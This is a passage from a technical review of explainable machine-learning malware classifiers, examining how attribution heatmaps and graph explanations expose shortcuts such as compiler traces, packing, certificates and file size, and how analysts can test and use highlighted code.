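de Jonge suggests that the network used .eh_frame to work out which compiler had built a program, and so to narrow down the possible families. This is plausible for Windows programs, because GNU compilers produce that section and Microsoft's normally don't. The clue is fragile, as de Jonge points out, because an attacker could strip the section or switch compilers. It could also be an accident of the dataset. Someone generated these files synthetically, so a compiler shared by all files of a family may reflect how they made the dataset rather than how criminals work.

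The heat on .eh_frame may also have spread from .rdata next to it, so it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on .eh_frame. Overwriting only .eh_frame in every file would test whether it does. The same issue arises with control flow graphs, because compilers add start-up code to nearly every program. If an explanatory subgraph covers this code, the analyst should look for the same blocks in harmless programs built with the same compiler.

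The dataset at first had an even more obvious shortcut. According to Rietveldt, early networks focused disproportionately on debug sections, which hold information for programmers and are often missing from real malware. The people preparing the files therefore stripped these sections. Explanations helped expose this shortcut, but the networks trained afterwards could still use other traces of the compiler.

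Mohammed and Zhang studied this kind of substitution under controlled conditions. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on six mixes of 8,792 Windows programs. Half of each mix was packed malware and half was benign files, with the packed share of the benign files rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They explained each classifier with TRUSTEE, which trains a small decision tree to imitate the classifier and lists the features the tree uses. They repeated everything five times per mix, then searched the files for the top features.

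When all the malware was packed and no benign file was, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV". It occurred in 69% of the benign files and about 8% of the malware. As machine code, these four bytes save registers on the stack, which compiled functions commonly do when they begin. Packing hides this code, so the classifier had learned to recognise unpacked files.

Once 20% of the benign files were packed, byte patterns from digital certificates became the dominant features, and they remained so in all the later mixes. One of these patterns belongs to the identifier that marks a certificate for timestamping. In the mix with 40% of benign files packed, this pattern occurred in 63% of the benign files and 4% of the malware. Even when every file was packed, which removed packing as a shortcut, the classifier could still separate the classes by their certificates.

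A certificate is a better reason for a verdict than the patterns a compiler leaves in a file, because legitimate companies sign their software more often. But the classifier responds to the certificate's bytes and doesn't check whether the signature is valid. Mangle, one of the tools that Cardeira used to disguise malware, copies certificates from legitimate programs. Many small developers also don't sign their programs, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of malice.

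Mohammed and Zhang found similar features when they replaced TabNet with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and they attribute the shortcuts to the data. For the first mix, the published top features and importance scores for XGBoost match those for TabNet to three decimals in all five runs, probably because of a copying error, which slightly weakens the evidence. The two models' results for the other mixes differ in detail and support the conclusion.

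The results of a further test on EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, are harder to believe. In two of three runs, a single feature had an importance of 1.0, meaning that the imitating tree used nothing else. In one of these runs, the feature was an import called GetDC, which lets a program draw on the screen. A single import is unlikely to reproduce the verdicts of a classifier with more than 95% accuracy, so the tree may have been a poor imitation.

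The mixes also contained no unpacked malware. The first five did contain unpacked benign files, so readable code in those mixes was a reliable sign that a file was benign. The study shows that classifiers readily learn such a shortcut, but not what they would learn from a dataset that also contained unpacked malware.

### Traces of packing

A byte-image network can easily learn to recognise packing, and *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* uses byte images for that purpose. In a malware classifier, the same ability becomes a shortcut. In *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, Kalapala and Zhang (2026) added increasing numbers of packed benign programs to the training data of such a network. It recognised benign files more reliably at first, but then its results became unstable. It performed well on packers from the training set but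 very poorly on others. Attackers can exploit this weakness. According to the entry *Obfuscated Files or Information* in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, they can write packers that leave different traces from the well-known ones.

Even encrypted code can contain a usable pattern. Rietveldt encrypted code sections with XOR, which combines each byte with a byte of a key. If every file has the same key, identical code becomes identical encrypted code, so a network can learn a malware family's encrypted pattern. Overwriting the encrypted code with noise reduced F1 from above 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.88 in the two fixed-key versions, while F1 stayed at 0.98 with random keys. Noise was a good fill here because it removed the pattern but kept the texture. The network had apparently learned a pattern that a new key would erase without changing the program's behavior.

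Packing affects many features at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a classifier used. A packed file typically has random-looking (high-entropy) bytes, few imports and unusual section names. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) points out that the common version of SHAP replaces features with values from other files, one group at a time, so it can combine the entropy of a packed file with the long import list of an unpacked one. No real program looks like that, so the classifier's output on it means little. If SHAP ranks entropy above imports, it is safer to conclude only that the classifier relies on packing in some form.

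### When the reason is partly right

Most shortcuts don't replace the relevant evidence entirely. MalConv, for example, relied on both code and padding when Perasso and colleagues tested it. They ran the same test on a second byte-level network, BBDNN, which had also learned from EMBER. The 210 malicious files came in equal numbers from seven types, such as ransomware and keyloggers, and the 210 benign ones came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. The table gives each region's share of the squared Integrated Gradients:

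| Network | Files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | benign | 54% | 26% | 5% | 16% |
| MalConv | malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% | 33% |
| BBDNN | benign | 48% | 41% | 2% | 9% |
| BBDNN | malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% | 31% |

The summary score for each network is the code's share of attribution minus the shares of the irrelevant regions. A score near zero or below would mean that irrelevant regions matter about as much as code, or more. Both scores are clearly positive, 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN, but they combine benign and malicious files. For BBDNN on benign files alone, the table gives 0.48 − 0.41 − 0.02 = 0.05, so padding and the obsolete header together had nearly as much attribution as the code.

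Whether 41% is a lot depends on how much padding the files contain, because larger regions naturally collect more attribution, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge. BBDNN reads only the first 100 KB of a file. If a program has six sections and the usual 512-byte alignment, padding makes up at most 3% of those bytes, and a 41% share would be at least 13 times what its size predicts. Some programs align their sections to 4,096 bytes, which allows up to 24% padding. At that maximum, 41% would be less than twice the expected share. A table of this kind should therefore also give each region's share of the bytes.

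Both networks got a zero for the overlay because most of the files' overlays never reached them. Those files were longer than 1 MB, which is as much as MalConv reads. The zero is therefore no evidence that the networks would ignore an overlay in a smaller file.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies each byte's average gradient by the difference between that byte and a baseline, which in this study was a special symbol meaning "no file here". Padding usually consists of zeros, which differ from that symbol, so it can get attribution. With a baseline of zeros, there would be no difference, and zero padding would get no attribution. Neither baseline is wrong. The study's baseline is suited to measuring the effect of having padding instead of nothing, while a baseline of zeros is suited to measuring the effect of a byte differing from zero.

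Squaring also removes the sign, so the shares don't show whether the padding in a benign file counted for or against the verdict. All the benign files came from Microsoft, so the high values for padding may reflect Microsoft's build tools more than benign software in general.

The shares also can't show whether the verdict would change if the irrelevant part were removed. Suppose code adds 5 to the malicious score and padding adds 4, and a positive total means "malicious". In a network with a constant of −3, removing the padding lowers the total from 6 to 2, so the verdict stays the same. In a network with a constant of −7, it lowers the total from 2 to −2, so the verdict changes. The attributions are the same in both networks.

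Padding is easy to test because the program doesn't use it. An analyst can overwrite it with several different fills without changing what the program does. If the verdict stays the same with every fill, the 41% is not a serious objection to it. If the verdict changes, an attacker could change it in the same way.

### Faults in how the data were collected

Some shortcuts come from the laboratory. In *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues (2023) found several by explaining their own random forest classifiers. The classifiers took as input counts of events, such as opening a file or reading a registry key, logged while a program ran.

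Their first dataset had 700 malicious and 699 benign Windows programs, and the classifier was 100% accurate. SHAP explanations showed that it recognised benign programs by the absence of file and registry events in their logs. The logs had to be wrong, because the benign programs included Microsoft Word and Google Chrome, which open files all the time. The logging tool had produced events faster than the computer could save them, so new events overwrote old ones. After the team changed the logging method and collected the benign logs again, accuracy was 99.6%.

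The second dataset contained 148 malicious and 148 benign scripts for PowerShell, a Windows command language. Accuracy was again 100%, mostly because of four kinds of file event. One of them, a query for a file's extended attributes, occurred 78.9 times on average in the benign logs and 1.5 times in the malicious ones. When the researchers ran both sets of scripts in the same environments, the averages became 4.4 and 6.4. Accuracy fell to 85%, so the original classifier had evidently learned to recognise the computers the scripts ran on.

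The first dataset may still have this problem. Its malicious programs ran in a virtual machine and its benign ones on ordinary computers. The paper describes new benign logs but doesn't describe a common environment for both kinds of program. All four event types that revealed the environment in the second dataset are among the 11 most important features of the 99.6% classifier. They could reflect real differences between malicious and benign programs in the first dataset, but confirming this would require collecting new logs from both in shared environments.

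The explanations also revealed doubtful labels. One script labelled malicious only printed the sentence "My voice is my passport, verify me." Another cleared the system's event logs, which both attackers and administrators do. Gwak and colleagues removed such scripts from the training data. This is reasonable, but checking only misclassified files makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, so the check should also cover a sample of correctly classified files.

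In all these cases, the explanation identified a feature, and someone who knew Windows noticed that its values made no sense. A heatmap is less helpful because it could mark the part of an image where benign files differ from malicious ones, but it wouldn't show that half the events were missing.

### Shortcuts that no region can show

File size is a property of the whole file, so no heatmap can highlight it. Cardeira tested how well size alone predicts a file's class in the Delft dataset by training a random forest on it. The forest sorted unpacked files into the 14 classes with an accuracy of 1.000.

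According to Rietveldt, the median file is 81 KB for both Mirai and Gafgyt, and between 19 and 22 KB for six of the eight Windows classes. The forest can only have separated classes so similar in size by exact file sizes that recur within each class.

A network can detect the effect of file size on the layout, even though every image is resized to 224 × 224 pixels. A 20 KB file makes an image 64 pixels wide and 320 high. Another 512 bytes would add eight rows, and after resizing, everything near the end of the file would move up by five or six pixels. A heatmap might then mark a section boundary whose position, not its content, indicated the family.

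Graph classifiers can have a similar problem. If a network adds up the block vectors instead of averaging them, its score can depend on the number of blocks, and GNNExplainer can't attribute that effect to any particular edge.

Similarity between files is another shortcut that has no specific location in a file. Cardeira used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the files into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Measured with a similarity hash called TLSH, every unpacked file had a near-duplicate in a different part. A network could therefore score perfectly by remembering its training files, and its heatmaps could be faithful without revealing this. de Jonge's accuracy of 99.93% comes from a random split of the same collection, so it has the same weakness.

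The results for packed files are more varied. "Byte or pair images" here means the networks trained on ordinary byte images, their colour version or a table of byte pairs:

| Packing | Size alone | Best network, byte or pair images | Best network, any image | Files with a near-duplicate in another part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Mangle | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
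| UPX | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 57% |
| ZIP | 0.940 | 0.562 | 0.998 | 0% |
| MPRESS | 0.525 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0% |

The best evidence against the shortcuts comes from the files packed with MPRESS. It compressed seven of the eight Windows classes to between 25 and 29 KB, so a forest given only file size was right only about half the time. No file had a near-duplicate in another part of the data, yet the best network still reached 0.996. Adding simple entropy statistics to the size raised the forest's accuracy to 0.865, so these don't explain the network's result either. Cardeira concludes that the network uses shortcuts alongside features of the families that it has genuinely learned.

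That conclusion holds for the networks trained on MPRESS files, but it may not extend to the others, because Cardeira trained a separate network for each packer. Size was not informative enough for the MPRESS network, so it had to use something else. The network for unpacked files could have relied on size, and what it actually used remains unknown. Whatever the MPRESS network used could also be another artefact of the synthetic files, such as the compiler settings for each family.

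Cardeira's second argument is that the network given the table of byte pairs, whose dimensions don't depend on file size, also recognised every Botnet file packed with MPRESS. These files stood out by their size, at 95 to 96 KB. But the frequencies of byte pairs can still depend on file size, which weakens the argument. A packer adds an unpacking routine of roughly constant length, which makes up a smaller share of a larger file.

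The ZIP results are perhaps better evidence that networks don't always exploit size. Size alone would have given an accuracy of 0.940, but the networks with byte or pair images reached at most 0.562. They may be able to detect size only when the image contains recognisable structures whose positions change with size.

### Can an explanation reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

The debug sections and the missing events suggest that it can, but in both cases someone recognised the problem once the explanation pointed to it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this more systematically by planting shortcuts in image datasets. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. One class in the training data got a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a signal $c$ planted in class $j$, they added it to images that the network had assigned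 to other classes and measured how often the prediction changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\left(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\right)$$

They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using four methods other than Grad-CAM: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

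When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps of spurious networks mostly marked it. In the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where two random images score close to 0. All methods performed poorly on the blurred background. Like file size, blur has no distinct shape for a heatmap to outline.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms. Normal networks didn't use the tag, but their maps still had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 with the ideal map for a network that did. A tag is a sharp, high-contrast object, and gradients concentrate on such objects. In a byte image, a bright packed section surrounded by black padding could have the same effect, which is another reason to confirm a suspected shortcut by changing the file.

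The most important case is an image without the tag, because someone who doesn't suspect a tag has no reason to pick images that contain one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on such images and concluded that the maps don't clearly reveal the shortcut. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which counts as weak on the paper's own scale. The maps therefore did differ, but this is hard to interpret because the maps of two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much.

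More direct evidence comes from a study in which 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without any explanation, the median rating for the classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, so someone must first identify the suspected shortcut.

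In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information than people notice. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple drawings of shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on new networks. With heatmaps, it was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

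The classifier was still 84% accurate on images from the affected class that lacked the square. So the heatmaps contained traces of the shortcut, though in a form that people often can't recognise. But the classifier had been trained on 70 networks with that same shortcut, so this result doesn't give an analyst a way to find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

Later methods make the search more systematic. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks image regions by their importance to networks trained on the main task and to networks trained to recognise a suspected attribute. It then measures how closely the rankings agree after accounting for a third ranking. The agreement was strongest where the training data offered the most opportunity for a shortcut. A malware team could do the same with a network trained to recognise packers or compilers. If the regions of a file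 rank similarly for that network and the malware classifier, the two may be using the same clues. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses unknown shortcuts that vary between images. It maps candidate regions, then alters them to test whether the trained network's performance changes.

### Tests that settle more than a highlight does

The easiest first test is to train a small model on each suspicious property alone, such as file size, average entropy, the packer's name or the presence of a certificate. A high score shows that the shortcut is available, but not that the network uses it. A low score is more conclusive, because a property that gives 52.5% accuracy can't by itself explain the network's 99.6%. The team should also measure the network's accuracy on the files that the small model gets wrong. If there are none, as with size in the unpacked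 Delft files, the dataset can't show whether the network relies on the shortcut, and the team has to change the files to find out.

Next, to rule out memorisation, the team groups near-duplicates and puts each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the unpacked Delft files, these groups might be entire families. If so, no fair split exists, and the team can't use the dataset to test whether a network would recognise a new variant.

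Training on older files and testing on newer ones comes closer to real use. The malicious and benign files must cover the same period, or the date itself becomes a shortcut. If all the malware is from 2023 and the benign files are from a new Windows installation, a network can separate them by compiler version.

**Splitting the test files by packer is just as informative.** Rietveldt tested networks trained on unpacked files with packed ones. F1 was about 0.69 on files with XOR-encrypted code, which keep their layout, but at most 0.15 on files altered by UPX, MPRESS or Mangle. The failure on Mangle is the most informative because Mangle doesn't compress the program. It replaces telltale strings and copies a certificate into the file. The added certificate may cause the failure by lengthening the file, which shifts everything in the resized image. Appending the same number of meaningless bytes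 to unpacked files would test this.

The strongest test uses pairs of files that differ only in the suspected feature. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score works for malware with little change. Suppose an analyst suspects that a classifier treats any certificate as proof of safety. The analyst takes 1,000 flagged programs and appends a certificate copied from legitimate software to each. If 430 verdicts change to "benign", the score is 0.43. The analyst then repeats the test on the original programs with an equal number of random bytes in place of the certificate. If only 30 verdicts change, the certificate causes most of the effect. A copied certificate isn't valid for the new file, so none of those changes was justified.

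An analyst can change many suspected features without breaking the program, for example by renaming a section, filling the padding or packing harmless and malicious programs with the same tool. Compiler traces are harder to change in isolation, because building the same source code with a different compiler also changes the instructions. The analyst can instead overwrite only the exception-handling records, though the altered program may no longer run.

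A team that trains its own classifier can also test how common an accidental feature must be in one class before the network relies on it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes such an experiment with pictures of dogs, ships and cars. The researchers added a coloured square to a share of the dog pictures, trained a new network for each of 17 shares from 0% to 100%, and checked whether the square made the network classify other pictures as dogs. A malware team could do the same by adding a harmless marker to a growing share of one family. If the network already relies on the marker when 20% of the family has it, the team should look for any accidental feature that is at least as common in its real data.

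## Turning a highlighted region into evidence an analyst can use

Even a highlight that is faithful and free of obvious shortcuts gives only a location. To use it as a reason for calling the file malicious, an analyst has to work out what the program does there and how often harmless programs do the same.

### From a location to a behaviour

Reading code is slow, so analysts do it last in the workflow that Saqib and colleagues describe, after running the program in a sandbox (an isolated machine that records what the program does). A highlight lets them start reading earlier, at a promising place.

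The analyst first has to find that place in a disassembler. A heatmap leads to offsets in the file, but disassemblers normally show the addresses that the code will have in memory. The conversion is

$$\text{address} = \text{offset} - \text{section's start in the file} + \text{section's start in memory} + \text{base address}$$

If a program loads at address 400000h (the h marks hexadecimal numbers), and its .text section starts at offset 400h in the file and 1000h past the load address in memory, the byte at file offset 2A10h is at address 403610h. A cell of a coarse heatmap maps to a list of functions that overlap it, while an explanatory subgraph directly identifies particular blocks.

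Suppose the highlighted code is a loop that XORs every byte of a buffer with 55h. The loop decodes something, but many programs do that. The disassembler lists the callers of the function that contains the loop. One of them passes it bytes from .rdata and hands the result to a function that opens a network connection. A reasonable guess is that the program hides the address it connects to.

To check the guess, the analyst runs the program in a sandbox, stops it right after the loop and reads the buffer. If the buffer contains a web address, and the sandbox log records the program sending saved browser passwords there, the analyst has a finding that a colleague can verify without the classifier. If the buffer contains a licence key, the loop is probably part of harmless copy protection.

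A run without malicious activity is weaker evidence. The USENIX Enigma talk *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023), based on data from 5.6 million computers, describes malware that behaves differently on different machines or at different times. The analyst can use a debugger to force the highlighted function to run, but this shows only what the function does, not that the program would ever call it.

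### What Herath and colleagues found in the highlighted blocks

Herath and colleagues read the code of 11 to 15 files from each of their 11 malware families. They looked for unusual instructions in the 20% of blocks that CFGExplainer ranked highest, which would be about 1,470 blocks in their largest graph. They then inferred each program's behaviour from the Windows functions that these blocks call.

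Their published examples fall into four groups. The last column adds common harmless uses of the same instructions:

| Pattern | Families with an example | One example | Harmless uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Code manipulation" | 9 | A call to Sleep, then a new value in the register EAX | Almost any call whose result the program ignores |
| XOR obfuscation | 6 | XOR of a register with 87BDC1D7h | Checksums, hashing, encryption |
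| Instructions that do nothing | 2 | Six NOPs in a row | Padding between functions |
| Windows functions | 1 | CreateThread and ReadFile | Reading a file in the background |

The most frequent pattern, changing EAX right after a call, is also the weakest evidence. Functions return their results in EAX, so Herath and colleagues suggest that malware making this change may be tampering with a result. But Sleep only pauses the program and returns nothing, so changing EAX after it tampers with no result. In the Zlob example, the call is to wsprintfA, which formats text and returns the number of characters. Most programs have no use for that number, and compilers routinely reuse EAX for the next value.

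The XOR examples vary in how suspicious they are. XORing a register with itself sets it to zero, and Herath and colleagues rightly don't count this as obfuscation. Their Swizzor example XORs EAX with FFFFFFFFh, which flips every bit and is also the last step of the common CRC-32 checksum. An arbitrary-looking constant, such as the one in the table's Zbot example, is more suspicious, but the analyst needs to find out what data the program combines with it.

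The paper acknowledges that NOPs, which do nothing, also occur in benign programs. Its Vundo example is better evidence because it mixes useful instructions with several that copy a register to itself or swap it with itself, which compilers seldom do.

The most convincing interpretation is of Ldpinch, a malware family that steals passwords. The program starts a second process and two threads. One thread reads that process's output from a pipe (a channel between programs) and sends it over the network, and the other writes incoming network data into a pipe. The Windows functions involved are each common, but together they let someone elsewhere control the computer. Remote administration tools do the same with the owner's consent, so the analyst would still have to find out who installed the program and whether it hides.

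Herath and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen blocks or with benign programs, although their dataset included 88 benign ones. Both comparisons matter because a fifth of a program is a lot of code. Suppose a pattern occurs in one block out of 50 throughout a program of 1,000 blocks. The chance that 200 randomly chosen blocks contain it at least once is about

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

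so a reader would nearly always find the pattern, even if the highlight were random.

A fair test would give the reader equal-sized sets of highlighted and randomly chosen code, from both malicious and benign programs, without revealing which is which. If the reader found suspicious code in 14 of 15 highlighted sets and 13 of 15 random sets from the same malware, the highlighting would have helped very little.

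### How common the pattern is in benign software

A striking pattern can be weak evidence even if it is typical of a malware family. Suppose a block occurs in 90% of the family's files and 20% of benign programs. Before reading the block, the analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the file belongs to the family and a 99% chance that it is benign. Afterwards, the chance that it belongs to the family is

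$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.043$$

or about 4%. Among 10,000 such files, 90 malicious and 1,980 benign ones contain the block. If only 0.1% of benign programs had it, the result would be 90%. The share of benign programs with the block therefore matters much more here than whether 90% or 100% of the family has it.

The analyst can estimate that share by searching a collection of benign programs for the same instructions, allowing for different registers and addresses. The collection has to be large, because even if none of 300 programs contains the block, the true share could still be about 1%, and the chance of malware could be as low as 48%. With no match in 3,000 programs, the chance of malware would be at least about 90%. The collection should also include installers, games and remote administration tools, because these often use techniques that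 malware uses.

An analyst who works only on flagged files starts with a higher probability that a file is malicious. If half of them are malicious, the same figures seem to raise the probability from 50% to 82%, but this counts the evidence twice if the classifier flagged the files because of this block. Nearly all the flagged files then contain it, including the false alarms, so finding it leaves the probability close to 50%. The analyst needs evidence that the classifier didn't use, such as what the program does in the sandbox.

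Even observed behaviour can be ambiguous. Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) included a harmless program that opens websites when the user presses certain keys among the 20 test files in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*. The program intercepts the keyboard with the same technique as some keyloggers, and more than half of the experts called it malicious. An analyst who finds keyboard interception therefore has to check whether the program stores or sends what the user types.

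### Matching highlights with known code

Analysts would benefit from seeing how a highlighted region compares with known malware. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) developed SubMatch for this purpose in *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection*. They trained graph networks on control flow graphs from a collection of 115 malicious and 320 benign programs. From each training file that a network classified correctly, they extracted a connected subgraph with high explanation scores and ran it through the same network. If the network gave the subgraph the same label as the whole file, they stored it as a malicious or benign prototype.

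When the network flags a new file, SubMatch searches the file's graph for the stored prototypes. A block gains one point for each malicious prototype it matches and loses one for each benign prototype it matches. If it matches both kinds, only the malicious matches count.

With exact matching, the best setting found a prototype in 16 of the 23 malicious test files, and no file matched a benign prototype. This is encouraging because an exact match leads the analyst to an earlier file whose behaviour may already be documented. But Shokouhinejad and colleagues call a prototype verified when the network labels it correctly, even if no one has read the code and found malicious behaviour. The matching code could be a library or a compiler's start-up routine that happened to be common in the malware.

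The scoring rule also doesn't account for how common a pattern is in benign programs. A block that matches one malicious prototype and 50 benign ones still gets a score of +1. Some blocks did match both kinds when the researchers allowed small differences in the block contents. SubMatch runs only on flagged files, so the experiment doesn't show how often malicious prototypes match benign programs. Running it on the benign test files would help to measure this. A library of prototypes that analysts had read and named, such as "steals browser passwords", would also make each match more informative.

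### Functions that experts had annotated

MalwareExpert, introduced in *Guided Malware Sample Analysis based on Graph Neural Networks*, compares highlights with functions that people have already examined. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained a network on function call graphs and explained its verdicts with GNNExplainer and two methods that remove one edge at a time. One method removes only the edge, and the other also removes the functions at both ends. Both rank edges by how much the removal changes the benign score.

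For the comparison, the researchers used Lumina, a service where users of the IDA Pro disassembler share function names and comments. They excluded standard library functions and assumed that people annotate the functions that matter to their analysis. They then measured what share of the top-ranked edges they needed to get within a few calls of every annotated function.

The test covered three pieces of ransomware. With a limit of three calls, GNNExplainer needed only 2% of the edges for Phobos, about 16 of 807. It generally did better than the two methods that remove edges. But those methods directly measure an edge's effect on the verdict, so the explainer that came closest to the experts' functions isn't necessarily the most faithful.

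Three calls is a generous limit. A function in Phobos makes 2.8 calls on average, so three calls can reach roughly 30 of its 291 functions in each direction. Sixteen randomly chosen edges might therefore also be within three calls of most annotated functions. Chen and colleagues don't report a random baseline, which makes the 2% hard to interpret.

For WannaCry, GNNExplainer needed 90% of the edges, although the network detected this kind of malware well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network had learned general signs of malware, such as code that makes a program start with the computer, rather than the file search and encryption typical of ransomware. After they added 200 ransomware files to the training data and retrained the network, detection remained similar, but GNNExplainer needed only 15% of the edges for WannaCry.

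The drop is more informative than the 2% for Phobos because the program, the annotated functions and the limit were the same both times. It suggests that a network can give the right verdict for reasons that don't lead an analyst to the most useful code. But the measure requires every annotated function to be within reach, so a single remote function could account for much of the 90%. Separating the effect of the new files from chance would also require several retrained networks.

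Chen and colleagues also compared some highlights with published reports and their own code analysis. For Phobos, the highlighted functions searched for files and encrypted them. For AZORult, which steals information, the highlight included functions that collect data from Internet Explorer. Following the calls two steps further led to functions that take passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An analyst can realistically use a highlight this way, as a starting point for following calls.

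The highlight can also be useful for a packed file. In WastedLocker, ransomware with its own packer, the ten top-ranked edges included the functions that decrypt and load the hidden program. An analyst could stop the program after decryption and read the real code. But these case studies, like the code reading by Herath and colleagues, did not compare the highlights with random ones, and the readers already knew what the malware was supposed to do.

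### What analysts look at

Aonzo and colleagues tested 38 experts and 72 novices with an online game. Players had an hour to classify 11 malicious and 9 benign files using sandbox reports. Each report began blank, and players spent points to reveal up to 15 kinds of information, such as network traffic or text strings. This showed which information they wanted most. On average, the experts classified 16.1 of the 20 files correctly and the novices 13.7.

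The researchers also trained a random forest and a convolutional network on 21,944 such reports and ranked the same kinds of information with SHAP. (The models didn't get antivirus results, so the ranking leaves these out.)

| Rank | Random forest | Convolutional network | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resources | Resources | Network |
| 2 | Services | Sections | Processes |
| 3 | Header | Network | File system |
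| 4 | Network | Loaded libraries | Signature |
| 5 | Signature | Header | Registry |

Resources, which are the icons, menus and other data stored inside a program, ranked first for both models and last for the experts. The experts mostly wanted to know what the program did when it ran, while the models relied more on properties of the file. One reason for this difference may be that 83% of the reports lacked at least one kind of runtime information.

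Aonzo and colleagues found that malware often hides other programs or large blocks of raw data in the resource section. An analyst could easily dismiss a faithful highlight of that section as a mistake, but this would be premature without extracting the data, which takes little time. A hidden program that the malware later installs would be strong evidence. If the analyst finds only icons, the highlight is no reason to block the file.

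The game also tested how players respond to a wrong verdict. One file was WinDirStat, a harmless tool that shows disk usage, but its report listed five antivirus programs that had flagged it. Among the players who looked at the antivirus results, 23 of 28 experts still classified it correctly, but only 20 of 61 novices did.

The novices' error rate on this file was 67%, compared with an average of 43% on benign files, so the false alarms probably misled some of them. The experts' error rate was 18%, below their average of 26% on benign files, so there is no sign that the false alarms misled them as a group. However, these verdicts came without explanations, and a wrong verdict with a convincing heatmap might have more influence.

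### Whether explanations help people reject wrong verdicts

Direct evidence about malware analysts is scarce. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, knew of no systematic user study of explainable malware detection, and the only expert evaluation they found had one participant. For that evaluation, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, trained a classifier on 135 properties of PDF files and showed a malware expert the top ten features according to eight explanation methods.

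The expert, who had more than ten years of experience, immediately decided to use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first, which meant choosing by plausibility. A method that ranked other features first could have been more faithful, and the expert could not tell from the table. The expert also asked for actual files in which a feature had helped and for an explanation in words. Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations' agreement with expert knowledge as medium and their practical usefulness as low to medium.

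Li and Gadyatskaya point out that even measuring this agreement is difficult, because explainers score features on a continuous scale while people tend to mark them as important or unimportant. A score of 0.6 could count as either, depending on the threshold. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds would at least show how much the result depends on that choice.

*Too Much to Trust?* (2025), a newer and larger study, surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24 to find out which explanations analysts in security operations centres consider trustworthy and useful. Their answers can guide the design of a tool, but whether explanations improve decisions needs a separate test, because an analyst may trust an explanation that leads to worse ones.

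Studies from other fields give reason for concern. Li and Gadyatskaya describe an experiment on diabetes care in which explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, without improving their performance. The effect may also depend on the person. In Cau and Spano's (2025) study of AI-assisted decisions, when the system was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single decisions reduced overreliance among people who don't particularly enjoy demanding thinking and increased it among people who do. Malware analysts probably belong mostly to the second group, but the result may not carry over to them.

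A convincing test would give analysts a mix of correct and incorrect verdicts with no highlight, the real highlight, or a random highlight of the same size. It would mainly measure how many wrong verdicts they accepted and how many correct ones they rejected. If random highlights increased acceptance as much as real ones, the analysts would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Until such results exist, a sensible precaution is to have analysts write down what the highlighted code does before they learn the verdict.

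### Reports written by language models

A language model can describe a highlighted region in words, which is what Bhusal and colleagues' expert wanted. Li and Gadyatskaya describe an earlier system, XMal, that finds the features of an Android app most important to its classifier and turns them into a description of the malicious behaviour. A current language model can do the same with a list of top-ranked features and some background knowledge about malware.

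A language model's written explanation can't be more faithful to the classifier than the feature list it is based on. If the explainer wrongly ranks high entropy first, the language model may write that the program was flagged because it hides its code to avoid detection. That motive comes from the language model's background knowledge, not from the classifier or the file. A reader can easily mistake the fluent sentence for stronger evidence than the score behind it.

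The alternative is to give the model the disassembled program, and perhaps a sandbox log, and ask what the program does. Suppose its report describes a function that lists the user's documents, encrypts them and deletes the originals, and gives the address of each step. If an analyst checks those addresses and sees the same events in a sandbox, the report justifies calling the file malicious, even if no classifier ever flagged it.

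For the same reason, the report doesn't explain the classifier. An analyst can confirm from the code that a program encrypts documents, but testing whether the classifier flagged it for that reason requires masking or removing the encryption routine and running the classifier again. The classifier may have responded only to the packer, even if blocking the file is right.

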